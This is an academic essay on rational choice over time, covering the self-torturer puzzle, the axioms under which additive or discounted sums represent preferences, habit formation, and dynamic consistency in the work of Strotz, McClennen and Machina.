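Most philosophers who discuss the self-torturer roughly agree that he should advance for a while, take the money and stop before the pain gets bad. They disagree about why he should stop at a setting when he would prefer the next one. Michael Bratman argues that he should make a plan and keep to it. People depend on plans to do anything that takes a long time, so Bratman thinks there is rational pressure to keep to a plan unless something is wrong with it. He adds a *no-regret condition*, which counts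 against dropping a plan when one can expect to regret dropping it but not keeping it. David Gauthier and Edward McClennen also defend sticking resolutely to plans.

Suppose the self-torturer plans to stop at setting 25 but, on getting there, prefers 26. Bratman thinks he should ask himself what will happen if he goes on, and that he may reasonably expect to slide all the way to 1000 and regret it. If Bratman is right, going from 25 to 26 is a mistake. An evaluator who knew about the plan could mark down that step and none of the earlier ones, so scoring each step separately would be enough as long as the man's plan counted as part of his situation.

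Tenenbaum and Raffman don't see why he should expect the slide. A rational man who passes 25 has good reason to think he will stop before the pain becomes unbearable. If he stops at 26, he has another payment and pain he can't distinguish from the pain he planned for. It seems harsh to call that irrational. White has a different objection, which seems decisive against using plans alone. A man who never makes a plan, and just assumes he will stop in time, breaks no plan when he ends up at 1000, but he has still gone wrong. His mistake wasn't simply failing to plan, because another man without a plan might stop at a comfortable setting.

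White therefore judges the self-torturer by the plans it would have been reasonable to make at the start, whether or not he made one. He may advance only if doing so would have been a step in such a plan, which an evaluator can check. But Portmore asks why someone at setting 900 who cares only about money and pain should care whether his next move fits a plan he never made.

In his own answer, Portmore concedes that the next setting is always better by the man's preferences, but denies that the man therefore ought to advance. His example is Quintin, who has resolved to stop at 50 and is now tempted to go to 51. Quintin could get to 51 by knocking the dial accidentally, but nobody can choose to do something by accident. Or he could get there by reconsidering his resolution because of the temptation it was meant to defeat. Portmore thinks Quintin would then be responding wrongly to his reasons,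 provided that the resolution was permissible and nothing relevant has changed. He also thinks that nobody ought to do what they can do only by responding wrongly to their reasons.

Portmore accepts the surprising implication that if Quintin could take a pill that would advance him to 51, he should take it. Being at 51 is therefore better for Quintin, even though he ought not to turn the dial to get there. An evaluator could then rate the result higher than the decision, and would have to say which one the score was for.

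On Portmore's view, someone without a plan is still open to criticism, because he has a duty to resolve on a stopping point once going on without a resolution would risk carrying him past every setting he would be content with. Each advance after that is a mistake. This places the errors in particular weeks, but the week in which a resolution becomes necessary is presumably about as hard to identify as the week in which the pain becomes too much.

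Tenenbaum and Raffman think that a vague project comes with one requirement and many permissions. The requirement is to do enough of the relevant sort of thing over the whole period. Each permission allows a person to work on the project at a particular moment, even when something else would be best at that moment. The self-torturer has two such projects, a life fairly free of pain and enough money. The first permits him to refuse an offer, and the second rules out refusing them all. He is rational if he uses his permissions so that both projects turn out acceptably, and Tenenbaum and Raffman no longer try to identify the week in which he should stop. The permissions have limits, so the writer may not stay at her desk when she could be saving someone she loves from a burning building.

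If he never stops, he fails the requirement, although no single advance broke it. Tenenbaum and Raffman call this "top-down irrationality", in which a pattern of action is irrational although none of the actions in it are. They contrast their view with that of the decision theorist Paul Weirich, whose principle implies that swimming the English Channel makes sense only if each moment of the swim is the best thing the swimmer could do at that moment. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Tenenbaum (2020) has since developed a general theory of instrumental rationality that allows such permissions.

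Portmore complains that the self-torturer can't learn from Tenenbaum and Raffman's account whether he may advance the dial this week. That is a serious shortcoming for the self-torturer, who has to decide. Tenenbaum and Raffman more or less accept it, since they think a person with vague projects has no best stopping point and that rationality isn't always a matter of calculation. In their example, someone takes a break from writing an important memo to browse the web. She has no formula for when to stop browsing, and usually she just stops with enough time left. The complaint matters much less to someone judging the trajectory afterwards, who needs to know only whether she finished the memo in an acceptable way.

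According to the encyclopedia's summary of her view, Chrisoula Andreou (2023) holds that rationality requires taking into account people's appraisals of outcomes as well as their preferences between them. The self-torturer can find some settings acceptable and others terrible even though his preferences form a loop and no setting is best. Our researcher would therefore do better to ask him how he is doing, offering answers such as "fine", "bearable" and "terrible", than to ask whether this week is better than last week. Around some settings he will hesitate between two answers, and he may answer differently on different days. But at 1000 he won't say "fine", whatever he said about moving up from 999.

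### A different self each week

All these solutions treat the man as one person who lives through a series. Hedden rejects that starting point in *Time-Slice Rationality*. He argues that, for judging rationality, a person's relation to her own past and future selves isn't importantly different from her relation to other people. He treats the *time-slice*, meaning the person as she is at one time, as the thing that can be rational or irrational. Lenman's *Reasons without Humans*, a review of Hedden's book on the subject, describes the book's two central claims. The first is that every requirement of rationality concerns a single time. The second is that your beliefs about your own attitudes at other times should play the same role in deciding how to be now as your beliefs about other people's attitudes.

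Hedden's view rests partly on puzzle cases about what makes someone the same person over time, but ordinary plans can also make it attractive. Portmore discusses an example of Andreou's in which A books a yoga retreat for B, knowing that B will want to spend the time on her dissertation. It isn't irrational for B to cancel just because that defeats A's purpose, and Andreou doesn't think it would make a difference if A and B were the same woman in January and March. Portmore agrees, as long as she has really changed her mind about whether the retreat or the dissertation matters more. He replies that the self-torturer hasn't changed his mind, because the self-torturer's ranking is the same every week.

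If Hedden is right, the self-torturer's old plan to stop at 25 has no special authority over him, and there is no top-down irrationality. At 600, he is responsible only for what he does at 600. A defender of the view could still fault him at that point, because he has told himself hundreds of times that he will stop soon and has been wrong every time, so his present evidence hardly supports believing it again. The amnesiac has no such evidence, which would explain, without appealing to the series, why he seems blameless. This is a good reply, but it treats the man's mistake as one of prediction, and it doesn't identify the week in which his optimism became unreasonable any better than the other accounts do.

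Some critics think that rationality needs requirements that extend over time. *Time-slice rationality and filling in plans* (2017) argues for at least one, a requirement to fill in the details of one's partial plans. A woman who decides to write a book but never decides when to work on it would violate this requirement, although she might have nothing to reproach herself for on any particular day. Podgorski (2016) argues that even if Hedden's claim about single times were true, it wouldn't justify rejecting norms that apply across time.

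An evaluator doesn't have to settle this dispute, because Hedden's view still allows temporally extended preferences. A diner can have a preference at seven o'clock about her whole evening, and whether it is satisfied depends on what happens later, not on whether rationality binds her to her earlier self. The self-torturer's case is even clearer. If we treat him as a thousand different men, one for each week, every one of them prefers stopping at 0 to stopping at 1000. So they all agree that the series turned out badly, even if none of them is to blame.

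### Looking for the mistake

This makes the usual way of checking decisions unhelpful. Whether an auditor picks fifty of the self-torturer's thousand weeks at random or checks them all, she will find that he preferred each advance to staying put. Dividing the blame equally would penalize the first ten advances, which earned him \$100,000 while he was still comfortable. Putting all the blame on the last advance makes no more sense, since he would have been just as miserable at setting 999.

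The same difficulty can arise when one decision-maker acts for many people. Portmore imagines an official who has to decide how many citizens must reduce their carbon emissions. Whatever number she considers, she would prefer to order one fewer, yet she would rather order everyone to cut back than no one. If she exempts people one at a time, each exemption will look like an improvement, and she won't be able to tell by reviewing the cases individually which exemption she should have refused.

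The researcher could learn more from a single comparison between distant points, such as everyone cutting back and no one doing so. The self-torturer can make such a comparison himself, since he may try out any setting at the start of each week. But if she asks him only whether he would rather be back at 0, he may not say yes until it is too late, because the dial doesn't go back. She would do better to ask him, while he is still comfortable, to try the setting he will reach in two years if he keeps agreeing to turn the dial up.

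## The axioms under which a sum of step scores represents a preference

No step scores can match the self-torturer's preferences, because they form a loop. But someone whose preferences never loop can still rank trajectories in a way that no sum of step scores reproduces. In 1960 Gérard Debreu and Tjalling Koopmans separately published theorems about what else has to be true of her preferences for such a sum to represent them.

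### A by-product of measuring utility

When Samuelson introduced the discounted sum in 1937, choice over time wasn't his main subject. Fievet (2021), in *Decision over Time as a By-Product of a Measure of Utility*, shows that he wanted to measure utility. Economists could already learn from a woman's purchases that she preferred one basket of goods to another, but not how much better she thought it, since endlessly many utility scales fit the same purchases. Samuelson proposed to watch her spread a sum of money over time. He assumed that she would maximize

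$$J = \int_0^b U(x_t)\, e^{-\pi t}\, dt$$

where $x_t$ is her rate of spending at time $t$, $U(x_t)$ is the satisfaction it gives her at that moment, and $\pi$ is her discount rate. This is a sum of discounted step scores with the steps made vanishingly short. If unspent money earns interest at a rate $r$, her best plan satisfies

$$U'(x_t) = \lambda\, e^{(\pi - r)t}$$

where $U'$ is the value to her of spending one more pound and $\lambda$ is a constant.

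Suppose she discounts at 2 percent a year and her savings earn 5 percent. The value to her of an extra pound then falls by about 3 percent a year under her plan, so it halves in about 23 years. If her spending rises from £20,000 to £30,000 a year over that time, an extra pound must be worth half as much to her at £30,000 as at £20,000. Samuelson could also find her discount rate, because it equals the interest rate at which she would choose to spend the same amount every year.

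The method also produces a utility scale for people the formula doesn't fit. The woman's spending might rise because she gets used to each year's comforts and can't bear to cut back. The calculation would still turn her plan into a function $U$, and nothing in the result would show that it was wrong.

Samuelson admitted limitations that "almost certainly vitiate" the analysis "even from a theoretical point of view". One was the assumption that a person's satisfaction at each instant depends only on what she consumes at that instant. Yet he treated the additive form as an axiom that no observation could refute. Fievet thinks this position would be hard to defend today, because researchers can test whether a person's choices at one time depend on what she has at another.

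### Debreu's theorem

To test the formula, we have to start with a person's ranking of trajectories and find out whether any scores fit it. Let $x = (x_1, \ldots, x_n)$ be a trajectory in which $x_i$ is what happens in period $i$. A sum of step scores represents her ranking if there are functions $V_1, \ldots, V_n$ such that she likes $x$ at least as much as $y$ exactly when

$$V_1(x_1) + \cdots + V_n(x_n) \;\ge\; V_1(y_1) + \cdots + V_n(y_n)$$

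A scorer has far more freedom here than under the discounted sum, because each period has its own function. The same dessert may get 8 in the first period and 13 in the second.

Wakker (1988), in *The Algebraic versus the Topological Approach to Additive Representations*, gives a slightly generalized version of Debreu's theorem. Suppose that at least three periods matter to her, and that what happens in each can vary without gaps, as hours and pounds do. Then continuous scores that fit her ranking exist exactly when the ranking meets three conditions:

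1. She can compare any two trajectories, and her preferences are transitive.
2. Her preferences are continuous, so a small enough change to a trajectory never reverses a definite preference.
3. If two trajectories are the same in some period, replacing what happens then with something else in both of them doesn't change which one she prefers.

The third condition is separability over time. If $(x_{-i}, v)$ is the trajectory $x$ with $v$ put in its $i$-th period, then for all $v$ and $w$

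$$(x_{-i}, v) \succsim (y_{-i}, v) \iff (x_{-i}, w) \succsim (y_{-i}, w)$$

where $\succsim$ means "is at least as good as". By replacing one period at a time, we can change everything that the two trajectories have in common. The scores are also unique, apart from the choice of a unit and a zero.

It may seem odd that the theorem needs three periods. Suppose Ines plays the piano for $x$ hours on Saturday and $y$ hours on Sunday, and values the weekend at

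$$x + y + x^2 y$$

The last term is there because a long session on Saturday makes Sunday's playing more rewarding. More playing on either day is always better, whatever she does on the other, so her ranking meets all three conditions. One hour on either day alone is worth 1 to her, and two hours on either day alone are worth 2. If $A$ and $B$ are scores for Saturday and Sunday, it follows that

$$A(1) + B(0) = A(0) + B(1), \qquad A(0) + B(2) = A(2) + B(0)$$

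Adding these equations and cancelling gives $A(1) + B(2) = A(2) + B(1)$. So one hour on Saturday and two on Sunday would have to be exactly as good as two on Saturday and one on Sunday. But by Ines's formula, the first plan is worth 5 and the second is worth 7. No scores for the two days fit her preferences, although her preferences are separable.

Two periods therefore need an extra condition, the *Thomsen condition*. It requires $(a, u)$ to be as good as $(c, s)$ whenever $(a, t)$ is as good as $(b, s)$ and $(b, u)$ is as good as $(c, t)$. Ines violates it with $a = s = 1$, $b = t = 0$ and $c = u = 2$. *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu 1983, a reprint of his 1960 paper) relies on a result by Thomsen and Blaschke about when three families of curves can be turned into parallel straight lines. If we plotted Ines's weekends on a graph and joined up the ones she likes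 equally, a sum would fit her preferences only if we could stretch the two axes until all those curves were straight and parallel.

With a third period, separability is enough on its own. Suppose Ines can play on Monday too, and that one hour on any single day is as good as one hour on any other. She starts with one hour on Saturday, two on Sunday and none on Monday. By separability, moving the Saturday hour to Monday makes no difference to her, because Sunday stays the same. Nor does it matter to her if the two Sunday hours then move to Saturday, with Monday held fixed, and the Monday hour moves to Sunday, with Saturday held fixed. She now has two hours on Saturday and one on Sunday, and is no better or worse off than when she started. So if her preferences are separable over all three days, she can't prefer the longer Saturday.

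The theorem doesn't apply to menus, because dishes such as lasagne and cake don't lie on a continuum. Wakker notes that for a finite set of options, the necessary and sufficient conditions form an infinite sequence, which nobody can test in a straightforward way. Even continuity, which looks like a technicality, can have hard-to-spot consequences. In one of Wakker's examples, the observations are compatible with each condition by itself but not with all of them together.

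### Four meals

Showing that no scores fit a preference is much easier than showing that some do. Suppose a diner has two courses, each either a main course or a dessert. Of the four possible meals, only a main course followed by a dessert satisfies her, and she finds the other three equally disappointing.

Let $f$ be the score for whatever comes first and $s$ the score for whatever comes second. She prefers main–dessert to main–main, so

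$$f(\text{main}) + s(\text{dessert}) > f(\text{main}) + s(\text{main})$$

and dessert must score higher than main in second place. But she is indifferent between dessert–dessert and dessert–main, so

$$f(\text{dessert}) + s(\text{dessert}) = f(\text{dessert}) + s(\text{main})$$

and the two must score the same in second place. Both can't be true. Letting the scores vary with position doesn't help, because they already do.

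A scorer can still identify the best meal, for example by giving 1 point for a main course in first place, 1 for a dessert in second place and 0 for anything else. Main–dessert then scores highest with 2, main–main and dessert–dessert score 1 each, and dessert–main scores 0. However, the scores don't match the diner's preferences among the other three meals.

Those errors start to matter when someone adds up the scores from several evenings. Whatever the scores are, main–dessert and dessert–main together have the same total as main–main and dessert–dessert, because each pair of dinners includes each dish once as the first course and once as the second. The totals are equal even though the first pair gives her one good dinner over two evenings and the second gives her none.

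The problem is worse for a diner who wants one of each and doesn't mind the order. She likes both meals in the first pair and dislikes both in the second. Since the two pairs have equal totals, the scores can't put both meals she likes above both meals she dislikes, so a scorer can't even pick out the satisfying meals.

### The same scores in every period

Many preferences about order do pass Debreu's test. Slote's weights of 1 to 5 for the stages of a life are one example, since they give a later stage more weight without making its value depend on the earlier ones. Looking forward to things can have a similar effect. Frederick and colleagues describe a model of Loewenstein's in which a person's well-being now includes some of the discounted enjoyment she expects later. Suppose she has three weekends ahead, and on each one she feels half of next weekend's enjoyment in advance and a quarter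 of the enjoyment of the weekend after that. If the weekends themselves give her $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, her total is

$$v_1 + 1.5\,v_2 + 1.75\,v_3$$

because she enjoys the last weekend once when it comes and in part on both weekends before it. She would rather have the best weekend last, and a sum of step scores represents her preference perfectly well.

The discounted sum is more restrictive, because apart from the discount it uses the same score $u$ in every period. Koopmans (1960), in *Stationary Ordinal Utility and Impatience*, derived impatience from a few postulates about trajectories that never end. The important one for our purposes is *stationarity*. If two trajectories begin with the same thing $\alpha$, we can delete it from both and move everything else forward by one period without changing the preference:

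$$(\alpha, x_1, x_2, \ldots) \succsim (\alpha, y_1, y_2, \ldots) \iff (x_1, x_2, \ldots) \succsim (y_1, y_2, \ldots)$$

The woman with three weekends violates this. Viewed from the start, the third weekend counts 1.17 times as much as the second. If we delete the first weekend and start from the second, the third counts 1.5 times as much as the second.

To see what stationarity adds, suppose that scores $V_1, V_2, V_3, \ldots$ already represent a ranking. Put the same $\alpha$ at the front of every trajectory. Its score cancels from each comparison, so the remaining scores $V_2, V_3, \ldots$, applied to the shifted trajectories, must give the same ranking as $V_1, V_2, \ldots$ did. But the scores are unique apart from unit and zero. Each function must therefore be the one before it multiplied by some fixed number $\gamma$, plus a constant that makes no difference to any comparison. Calling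 the first function $u$, we get

$$u(x_1) + \gamma\, u(x_2) + \gamma^2 u(x_3) + \cdots$$

which is the discounted sum.

Bleichrodt, Rohde and Wakker (2008), in *Koopmans' constant discounting for intertemporal choice*, point out that Koopmans never specified which trajectories the preferences had to cover, and that his axioms unintentionally required utility to be bounded. Their corrected theorem requires separability only for the first two periods, so that trade-offs between today and tomorrow don't depend on what comes later. Stationarity extends this to the remaining periods. For example, to judge a trade-off between the fifth and sixth periods, we can delete the first four periods, which the trajectories share, so that the fifth and sixth become the first and second.

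Representing a preference as a sum of step scores takes more than separating today from the whole of the future. HET Website's *The Koopmans Axiomatization* lists a weaker postulate that requires only this separation: the ranking of today's options doesn't depend on what follows, and the ranking of what follows doesn't depend on today. In effect this divides time into two periods, and we saw from Ines's weekend that two aren't enough. A person whose preferences meet only the weaker condition may become more or less impatient depending on how much she consumes.

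The factor $\gamma$ has to be below 1 because the trajectories have no end. Bleichrodt and colleagues assume that a sufficiently remote future hardly affects preference, but without discounting it would always matter. This is a reason to discount an endless future, but it has little bearing on a dinner or a forty-year career. Frederick and colleagues similarly object that arguments that try to derive impatience from logic unrealistically assume people live forever.

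They also stress that Koopmans never claimed the discounted sum was psychologically plausible or a good guide to how people should choose. He wrote that he saw no clear reason why goods couldn't complement each other across periods. Economists nevertheless took his axioms as support for the model, and the axioms helped make it more popular.

Estimating a person's discount factor requires asking her about sequences as well as single rewards. Fievet discusses a result by Fishburn and Rubinstein about single rewards, each received at one date. If a reward $x$ after a delay of $t$ periods is worth $u(x)\,\gamma^t$, squaring every value leaves the ranking unchanged, so a discount factor of 0.9 with one set of scores fits her answers exactly as well as 0.81 with the squares of those scores. Squaring the scores and the discount factor can change the ranking of sequences, because the square of a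 sum isn't generally the sum of the squares. In Bleichrodt and colleagues' theorem about sequences, the discount factor is unique.

### When spending becomes a habit

Suppose a man's satisfaction with a month's spending depends on how far it exceeds half of what he spent the month before. Measuring his spending in hundreds of pounds, he values three months at

$$\sqrt{c_1} + \sqrt{c_2 - 0.5\,c_1} + \sqrt{c_3 - 0.5\,c_2}$$

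For the second and third months he can choose a thrifty plan, with £400 followed by £1,800, or an even plan, with £900 followed by £850. Leaving out the first month, which is the same for both plans, their values are:

| First month | Thrifty plan (4, 18) | Even plan (9, 8.5) |
|---|---|---|
| Spent nothing | $\sqrt{4} + \sqrt{16} = 6$ | $\sqrt{9} + \sqrt{4} = 5$ |
| Spent £800 | $\sqrt{0} + \sqrt{16} = 4$ | $\sqrt{5} + \sqrt{4} \approx 4.24$ |

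He prefers the thrifty plan after a month of spending nothing, but the even plan after a month of spending £800, because £400 then only just keeps up with his habit and gives him no satisfaction. No sum of separate scores for the three months can reproduce these preferences, because the first month's score cancels and leaves the same comparison in both cases. Experiments on sequences have found many violations of independence, although not all of them come from habits.

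Economists have had models of this kind for a long time. Frederick and colleagues trace the idea to James Duesenberry in 1952, and credit Robert Pollak (1970) and Harl Ryder and Geoffrey Heal (1973) with developing it formally. In the Ryder–Heal model the past affects present satisfaction only through a *habit stock*, a weighted sum of past consumption in which older consumption counts for less:

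$$z_t = \delta\, c_{t-1} + \delta^2 c_{t-2} + \delta^3 c_{t-3} + \cdots$$

Satisfaction in period $t$ is $u(c_t; z_t)$, and an extra pound is worth more when the stock is larger. The person's ranking of future plans may now depend on his past, but two pasts that leave him with the same stock must lead to the same ranking. If $\delta$ is 0.5, a man who spent £800 and then £400 has a stock of £400, and so does a man who spent nothing and then £800. The model must give both men the same ranking of future plans, even if the first feels that his standard of living is falling and the second feels that his is rising.

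Rozen's *Foundations of Intrinsic Habit Formation* (2010) provides axioms for several models in which habits act linearly, as they do in the example. Her approach is to wean a person off a habit by compensating him for it. The man in the example could be compensated for having spent £800 in the first month with an extra £400 in the second and, because spending that raises his habit again, an extra £200 in the third. The thrifty plan becomes (8, 20) and the even plan (13, 10.5), and their values are 6 and 5, the same as when he had spent nothing. So his preferences are in a sense independent of the past once he has been compensated for his habits.

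Giving up separability requires much more data. Suppose monthly spending comes in ten levels and we want to score a year. With separate scores for each month we need 120 numbers, and with stationarity as well we need only ten and a discount factor. If satisfaction also depends on the previous month's spending, we need 1,110 numbers, and if it depends on everything since January, we need more than a trillion. Habit models avoid this by assuming a formula, but we still have to estimate how strong the habit is and how fast it fades, and know or guess each person's habit stock at the start of the records.

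They also make planning harder. The man can't choose this month's spending by looking only at this month's satisfaction, since whatever he spends now will raise the standard for next month. The formula in the example also assigns no value to plans in which he spends less than half of what he spent the month before. Kochov explains that additive models remain appealing because they are tractable and make strong predictions, even though a growing number of findings are hard to reconcile with them. According to Zhou (2019), in *Survey Evidence on Habit Formation*, habit models have helped to explain important phenomena such as the equity premium puzzle, the question of why shares have earned so much more than safe investments. But Zhou also finds the literature divided or uninformative about some features of the habits.

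### Dessert after a main course as a separate dish

The main defence of separability is that the diner with four meals never violated it. A dessert after a main course and a dessert after another dessert are different things to her, and we were wrong to call both "dessert". If we give 1 point to "dessert after a main course" and 0 to everything else, the sum represents her preference exactly.

However, every other diner now satisfies the axiom too. To test separability, we take two meals that share a course and replace that course in both. No two of the four meals share a second course any more, because each second course includes a description of what came before it. Main–dessert and main–main still share a first course, but replacing it with a dessert would give a dessert followed by "dessert after a main course", which is impossible. Any ranking of the four meals therefore passes, because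 there is nothing left to test. As with the history-dependent scores of Bowling and colleagues, we can always assign the whole meal's value to its second course and call that a step score.

Debreu's theorem doesn't help here either, because it applies to people who can rank every combination of what might happen in each period. After the redescription, some of those combinations are impossible meals, and the diner would have to rank them too.

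Other redescriptions leave the axiom with some content. We could treat each evening's dinner as one item, so that main–dessert on Monday and dessert–main on Tuesday become two steps instead of four. Any dinner can go with any other, and we can ask whether the diner's ranking of Monday's and Tuesday's dinners depends on Wednesday's. It might, if she likes variety over the week. Similarly, we could describe the man's months by how much he spends above his habit, $h_t = c_t - 0.5\,c_{t-1}$. His total is then

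$$\sqrt{h_1} + \sqrt{h_2} + \sqrt{h_3}$$

and any three amounts from zero upward can occur together. Separability now amounts to the claim that his past makes no difference once we have compensated him for it. This would be false of a man whose habits went back two months, and we could find that out by offering him the compensated plans. A redescription is worth having when its items can still be recombined and somebody could turn out to violate the axiom.

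Philosophers have disagreed about who decides which descriptions of outcomes are acceptable. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), Broome argued against *moderate Humeanism*, the view that any coherent set of preferences should be rationally acceptable. If people may treat any difference as making two outcomes distinct, even the self-torturer could redescribe the outcomes so that his preferences no longer form a cycle, and coherence would rule nothing out. So there must be limits on which differences count, and setting them seems to require judging some preferences unreasonable in themselves. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, thinks Broome's argument has some force but doesn't defeat the moderate Humean. On Mamou's account, standard decision theory assumes that the description of a problem already includes everything relevant to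 the person choosing.

An evaluator has to write the description of each item she scores, so she can't assume it is detailed enough. She can start testing it without a theory of reasonable preferences, by asking a diner whether they would like a main course or a dessert next if they had just had a main course, and then if they had just had a dessert. If the answers differ, "dessert" is too coarse an item to score.

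## Consistent choice over time when the past still matters

A diner who wants dessert after a main course, but not after another dessert, may know exactly what she wants. A man who resolves on Sunday to start saving on Monday, and on Monday decides to start next week, is undermining his own plans. A list of their separate decisions doesn't reveal this difference, because it shows only that each of them chose one way on one occasion and another way on the next.

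### Changing one's mind as the date approaches

Strotz (1955), in *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, asked whether someone who picks the best plan today will still want to follow it later if everything turns out as expected, and concluded that in general they won't.

Suppose Tom can have £100 in week 10 or £130 in week 12. He values money in proportion to its amount, but multiplies anything $d$ weeks away by $1/(1 + 0.2d)$. The two rewards are then worth the following to him:

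| When Tom compares them | £100 in week 10 | £130 in week 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Week 0 | 33.3 | 38.2 |
| Week 8 | 71.4 | 72.2 |
| Week 9 | 83.3 | 81.3 |
| Week 10 | 100 | 92.9 |

For eight weeks Tom intends to wait for the larger sum, but by week 9 he wants the smaller one, although he has learned nothing new. A two-week wait reduces a reward's value by 29 percent if the wait starts now, but by only 12 percent if it starts in ten weeks. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, experiments suggest that people and other animals often reverse their preferences this way.

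With a constant discount factor of 0.9 a week, a two-week wait would always take off 19 percent. Tom would then prefer the £130 whenever he compared the two, and would have *dynamic consistency*, which means ranking the options for a later time now as one will rank them when that time comes. To find out when this happens in general, Strotz wrote the value of a plan, as a person sees it at time $\tau$, as

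$$\Phi_\tau = \int_0^T \lambda(t-\tau)\, u[C(t), t]\, dt$$

where $C(t)$ is what he consumes at time $t$, $u$ is the value of consuming it then, and $\lambda$ is a weight that depends on how far $t$ is from the present. He showed that a person who keeps reconsidering will confirm his earlier plans only if $\lambda(t) = k^t$ for some constant $k$, which is constant discounting.

Under Strotz's formula, people can discount at a constant rate, give some dates special importance, and still be consistent. Strotz might care especially about drinking champagne on 26 September because it is his birthday. That weight belongs to the calendar date, so it goes into $u$ and doesn't change as the day approaches. Slote's weights for the stages of a life work the same way. If a woman of twenty gives her old age five times the weight of her childhood, and still does at seventy, her weights give her no reason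 to abandon a plan.

The integral also starts at 0 rather than at the present, so the past stays in the calculation. Strotz mentions that a person may enjoy his memories. He later lets $u$ depend on earlier and later consumption in any way, however complicated, and the condition on $\lambda$ stays the same. So a preference can depend on history without making a person's choices inconsistent over time.

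The man with a spending habit shows why people have to take account of the past to choose consistently. He preferred the even plan after a month of spending £800, but the thrifty plan after a month of spending nothing. Suppose he plans to spend £800 and then follow the even plan. If he takes account of the £800 when the second month comes, he will still prefer the even plan. But if he compares the plans as though the first month had never happened, he will switch to the thrifty one and break his original plan.

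### Myopic, sophisticated and resolute choosers

For people like Tom, who really do change their minds, the literature distinguishes three ways of choosing. Lotito, in *Dynamic inconsistency in choice and different models of dynamic choice*, explains them with a 1976 example from the economist Peter Hammond. A man would most like to take an addictive drug for a while and stop before it harms him. His second choice is never to take it, and his last is to become an addict. But if he starts, he will become addicted and prefer to carry on.

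A *myopic* chooser does whatever looks best at each point, without asking whether he will stick to it. He starts taking the drug, intending to stop, and becomes an addict. A *sophisticated* chooser predicts what he will want later and rules out any plan he won't carry out. He knows he wouldn't stop, so he never starts. A *resolute* chooser makes the plan that looks best at the start and keeps to it, even when he later prefers something else. He takes the drug and stops in time, so he is the only one who gets what he most wanted.

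Strotz had already described the first two, and Edward McClennen added a full account of the resolute chooser in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990). Resolute choice resembles Bratman's advice that the self-torturer keep to his plan.

Probably few addicts could stop just because they had planned to. A more practical method, which Strotz calls precommitment, is to remove the tempting option in advance or attach a penalty to it. Strotz took his academic salary in twelve instalments instead of nine, although he could have earned interest by taking it sooner. Tom could similarly sign away the £100 in week 0. Strotz thought that people would precommit more often if they were surer of their future tastes and opportunities. Someone who precommits doesn't have to be resolute, because by the time he is tempted, he can no longer give in or would be penalised for doing so.

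McClennen and David Gauthier defend resoluteness by arguing that a rational person follows the way of deliberating that serves him best, even if it sometimes leads him to act against his interests. Gregory Kavka's toxin puzzle tests this view. A billionaire offers you a million dollars if, at midnight tonight, you intend to drink a toxin tomorrow afternoon that will make you ill for a day. You would get the money before it was time to drink, and you could keep it without drinking. Gauthier and McClennen think that if you did well to adopt the plan, you should go through with it. Many people find that absurd, since by then drinking would only make you ill.

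### One treat and two children

Machina (1989), in *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty*, gives a much less demanding case for keeping to a plan. A mother has one indivisible treat and two children. She would be equally happy for either child to have it, but she would rather toss a coin than choose between them. She tosses the coin and her daughter wins. Her son argues that she should toss again, because before the toss she preferred tossing a coin to giving his sister the treat. She refuses because he has had his chance.

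The mother's preference for tossing a coin goes back to a 1967 example by the economist Peter Diamond, which Bradley and Stefánsson retell in *Fairness, Ambiguity and Dynamic Consistency* with two people, Robbie and Bobbie. If it is equally good for either of them to receive some benefit, the result of the toss will be exactly as good as the result of choosing between them outright, however the coin lands. A theory that compares the results separately for heads and for tails must therefore rate the toss no higher than choosing outright. Many people think the toss is better because it gives both of them a chance. Diamond offered the example as a refutation of John Harsanyi's utilitarianism, which implies that the toss is no better.

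Bradley and Stefánsson suggest that a 50% chance of getting something can be worth more than half as much as getting it for certain. For example, suppose a chance $p$ of the treat is worth $\sqrt{p}$ to each child, and the mother adds the two values. Giving the treat to one child outright has a total value of $1 + 0 = 1$, compared with $\sqrt{0.5} + \sqrt{0.5} \approx 1.41$ for tossing a coin.

Once the daughter has won, the mother could give her the treat, give it to her brother, or toss again. An evaluator who looks only at who gets the treat will see two equally good options, and can't explain why giving it to the boy or tossing again would be wrong. An evaluator who counts the children's chances, but starts counting after the toss, will do worse. She will score a second toss at 1.41 and honouring the first at only 1. After the second toss she would recommend a third, and if the mother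 kept taking her advice, neither child would ever get the treat.

Machina's solution is to keep counting the chances that the children have already had. If the mother will toss again whenever her son loses, he wins with a probability of $1/2 + 1/2 \times 1/2 = 3/4$ and his sister with a probability of $1/4$. We can compare her three options on both ways of counting:

| After the daughter wins | Counting chances from now | Counting the first toss too |
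|---|---|---|
| Give her the treat | 1 | $\sqrt{1/2} + \sqrt{1/2} \approx 1.41$ |
| Toss again | 1.41 | $\sqrt{1/4} + \sqrt{3/4} \approx 1.37$ |
| Give it to her brother | 1 | $0 + \sqrt{1} = 1$ |

The last column compares whole plans, including the half in which the boy would have won. The mother now has a reason to honour the toss, which is the same preference for equal chances that made her toss the coin. Lotito quotes Machina's view that a risk someone has already run is gone because they have "consumed" it, not "gone in the sense of irrelevant".

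Lotito treats Machina's chooser and McClennen's resolute chooser as the same kind of agent. The two make the same choices in the cases she discusses, but the mother's behaviour is easier to accept than the addict's. The resolute addict has to stop even though he wants to go on, whereas the mother wants to honour the toss once she has made it.

### Hammond's case for looking only ahead

The case for ignoring what might have been is strongest when no concern like fairness is involved. Lotito describes a choice devised by Howard Raiffa. An urn holds 89 orange balls and 11 white ones, and you draw one at random. If it is orange, you get some prize $Q$. If it is white, you choose between $A$, a million dollars for certain, and $B$, a 10 in 11 chance of five million. Raiffa asks whether your choice after drawing a white ball would depend on $Q$, and whether it would differ from the one you would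 have announced before the draw. The sensible answer to both questions seems to be no.

Yet the most common preferences in the *Allais paradox*, a pair of choices between gambles, don't fit those answers. If $Q$ is a million dollars, planning to choose $A$ guarantees a million, and people tend to prefer that plan. If $Q$ is nothing, planning to choose $A$ gives them an 11 percent chance of a million, while planning to choose $B$ gives them a 10 percent chance of five million, and they tend to prefer $B$. But after a white ball is drawn, the options are the same in both cases. Someone with these preferences who then ignores $Q$ will make the same choice both times and break one of her plans.

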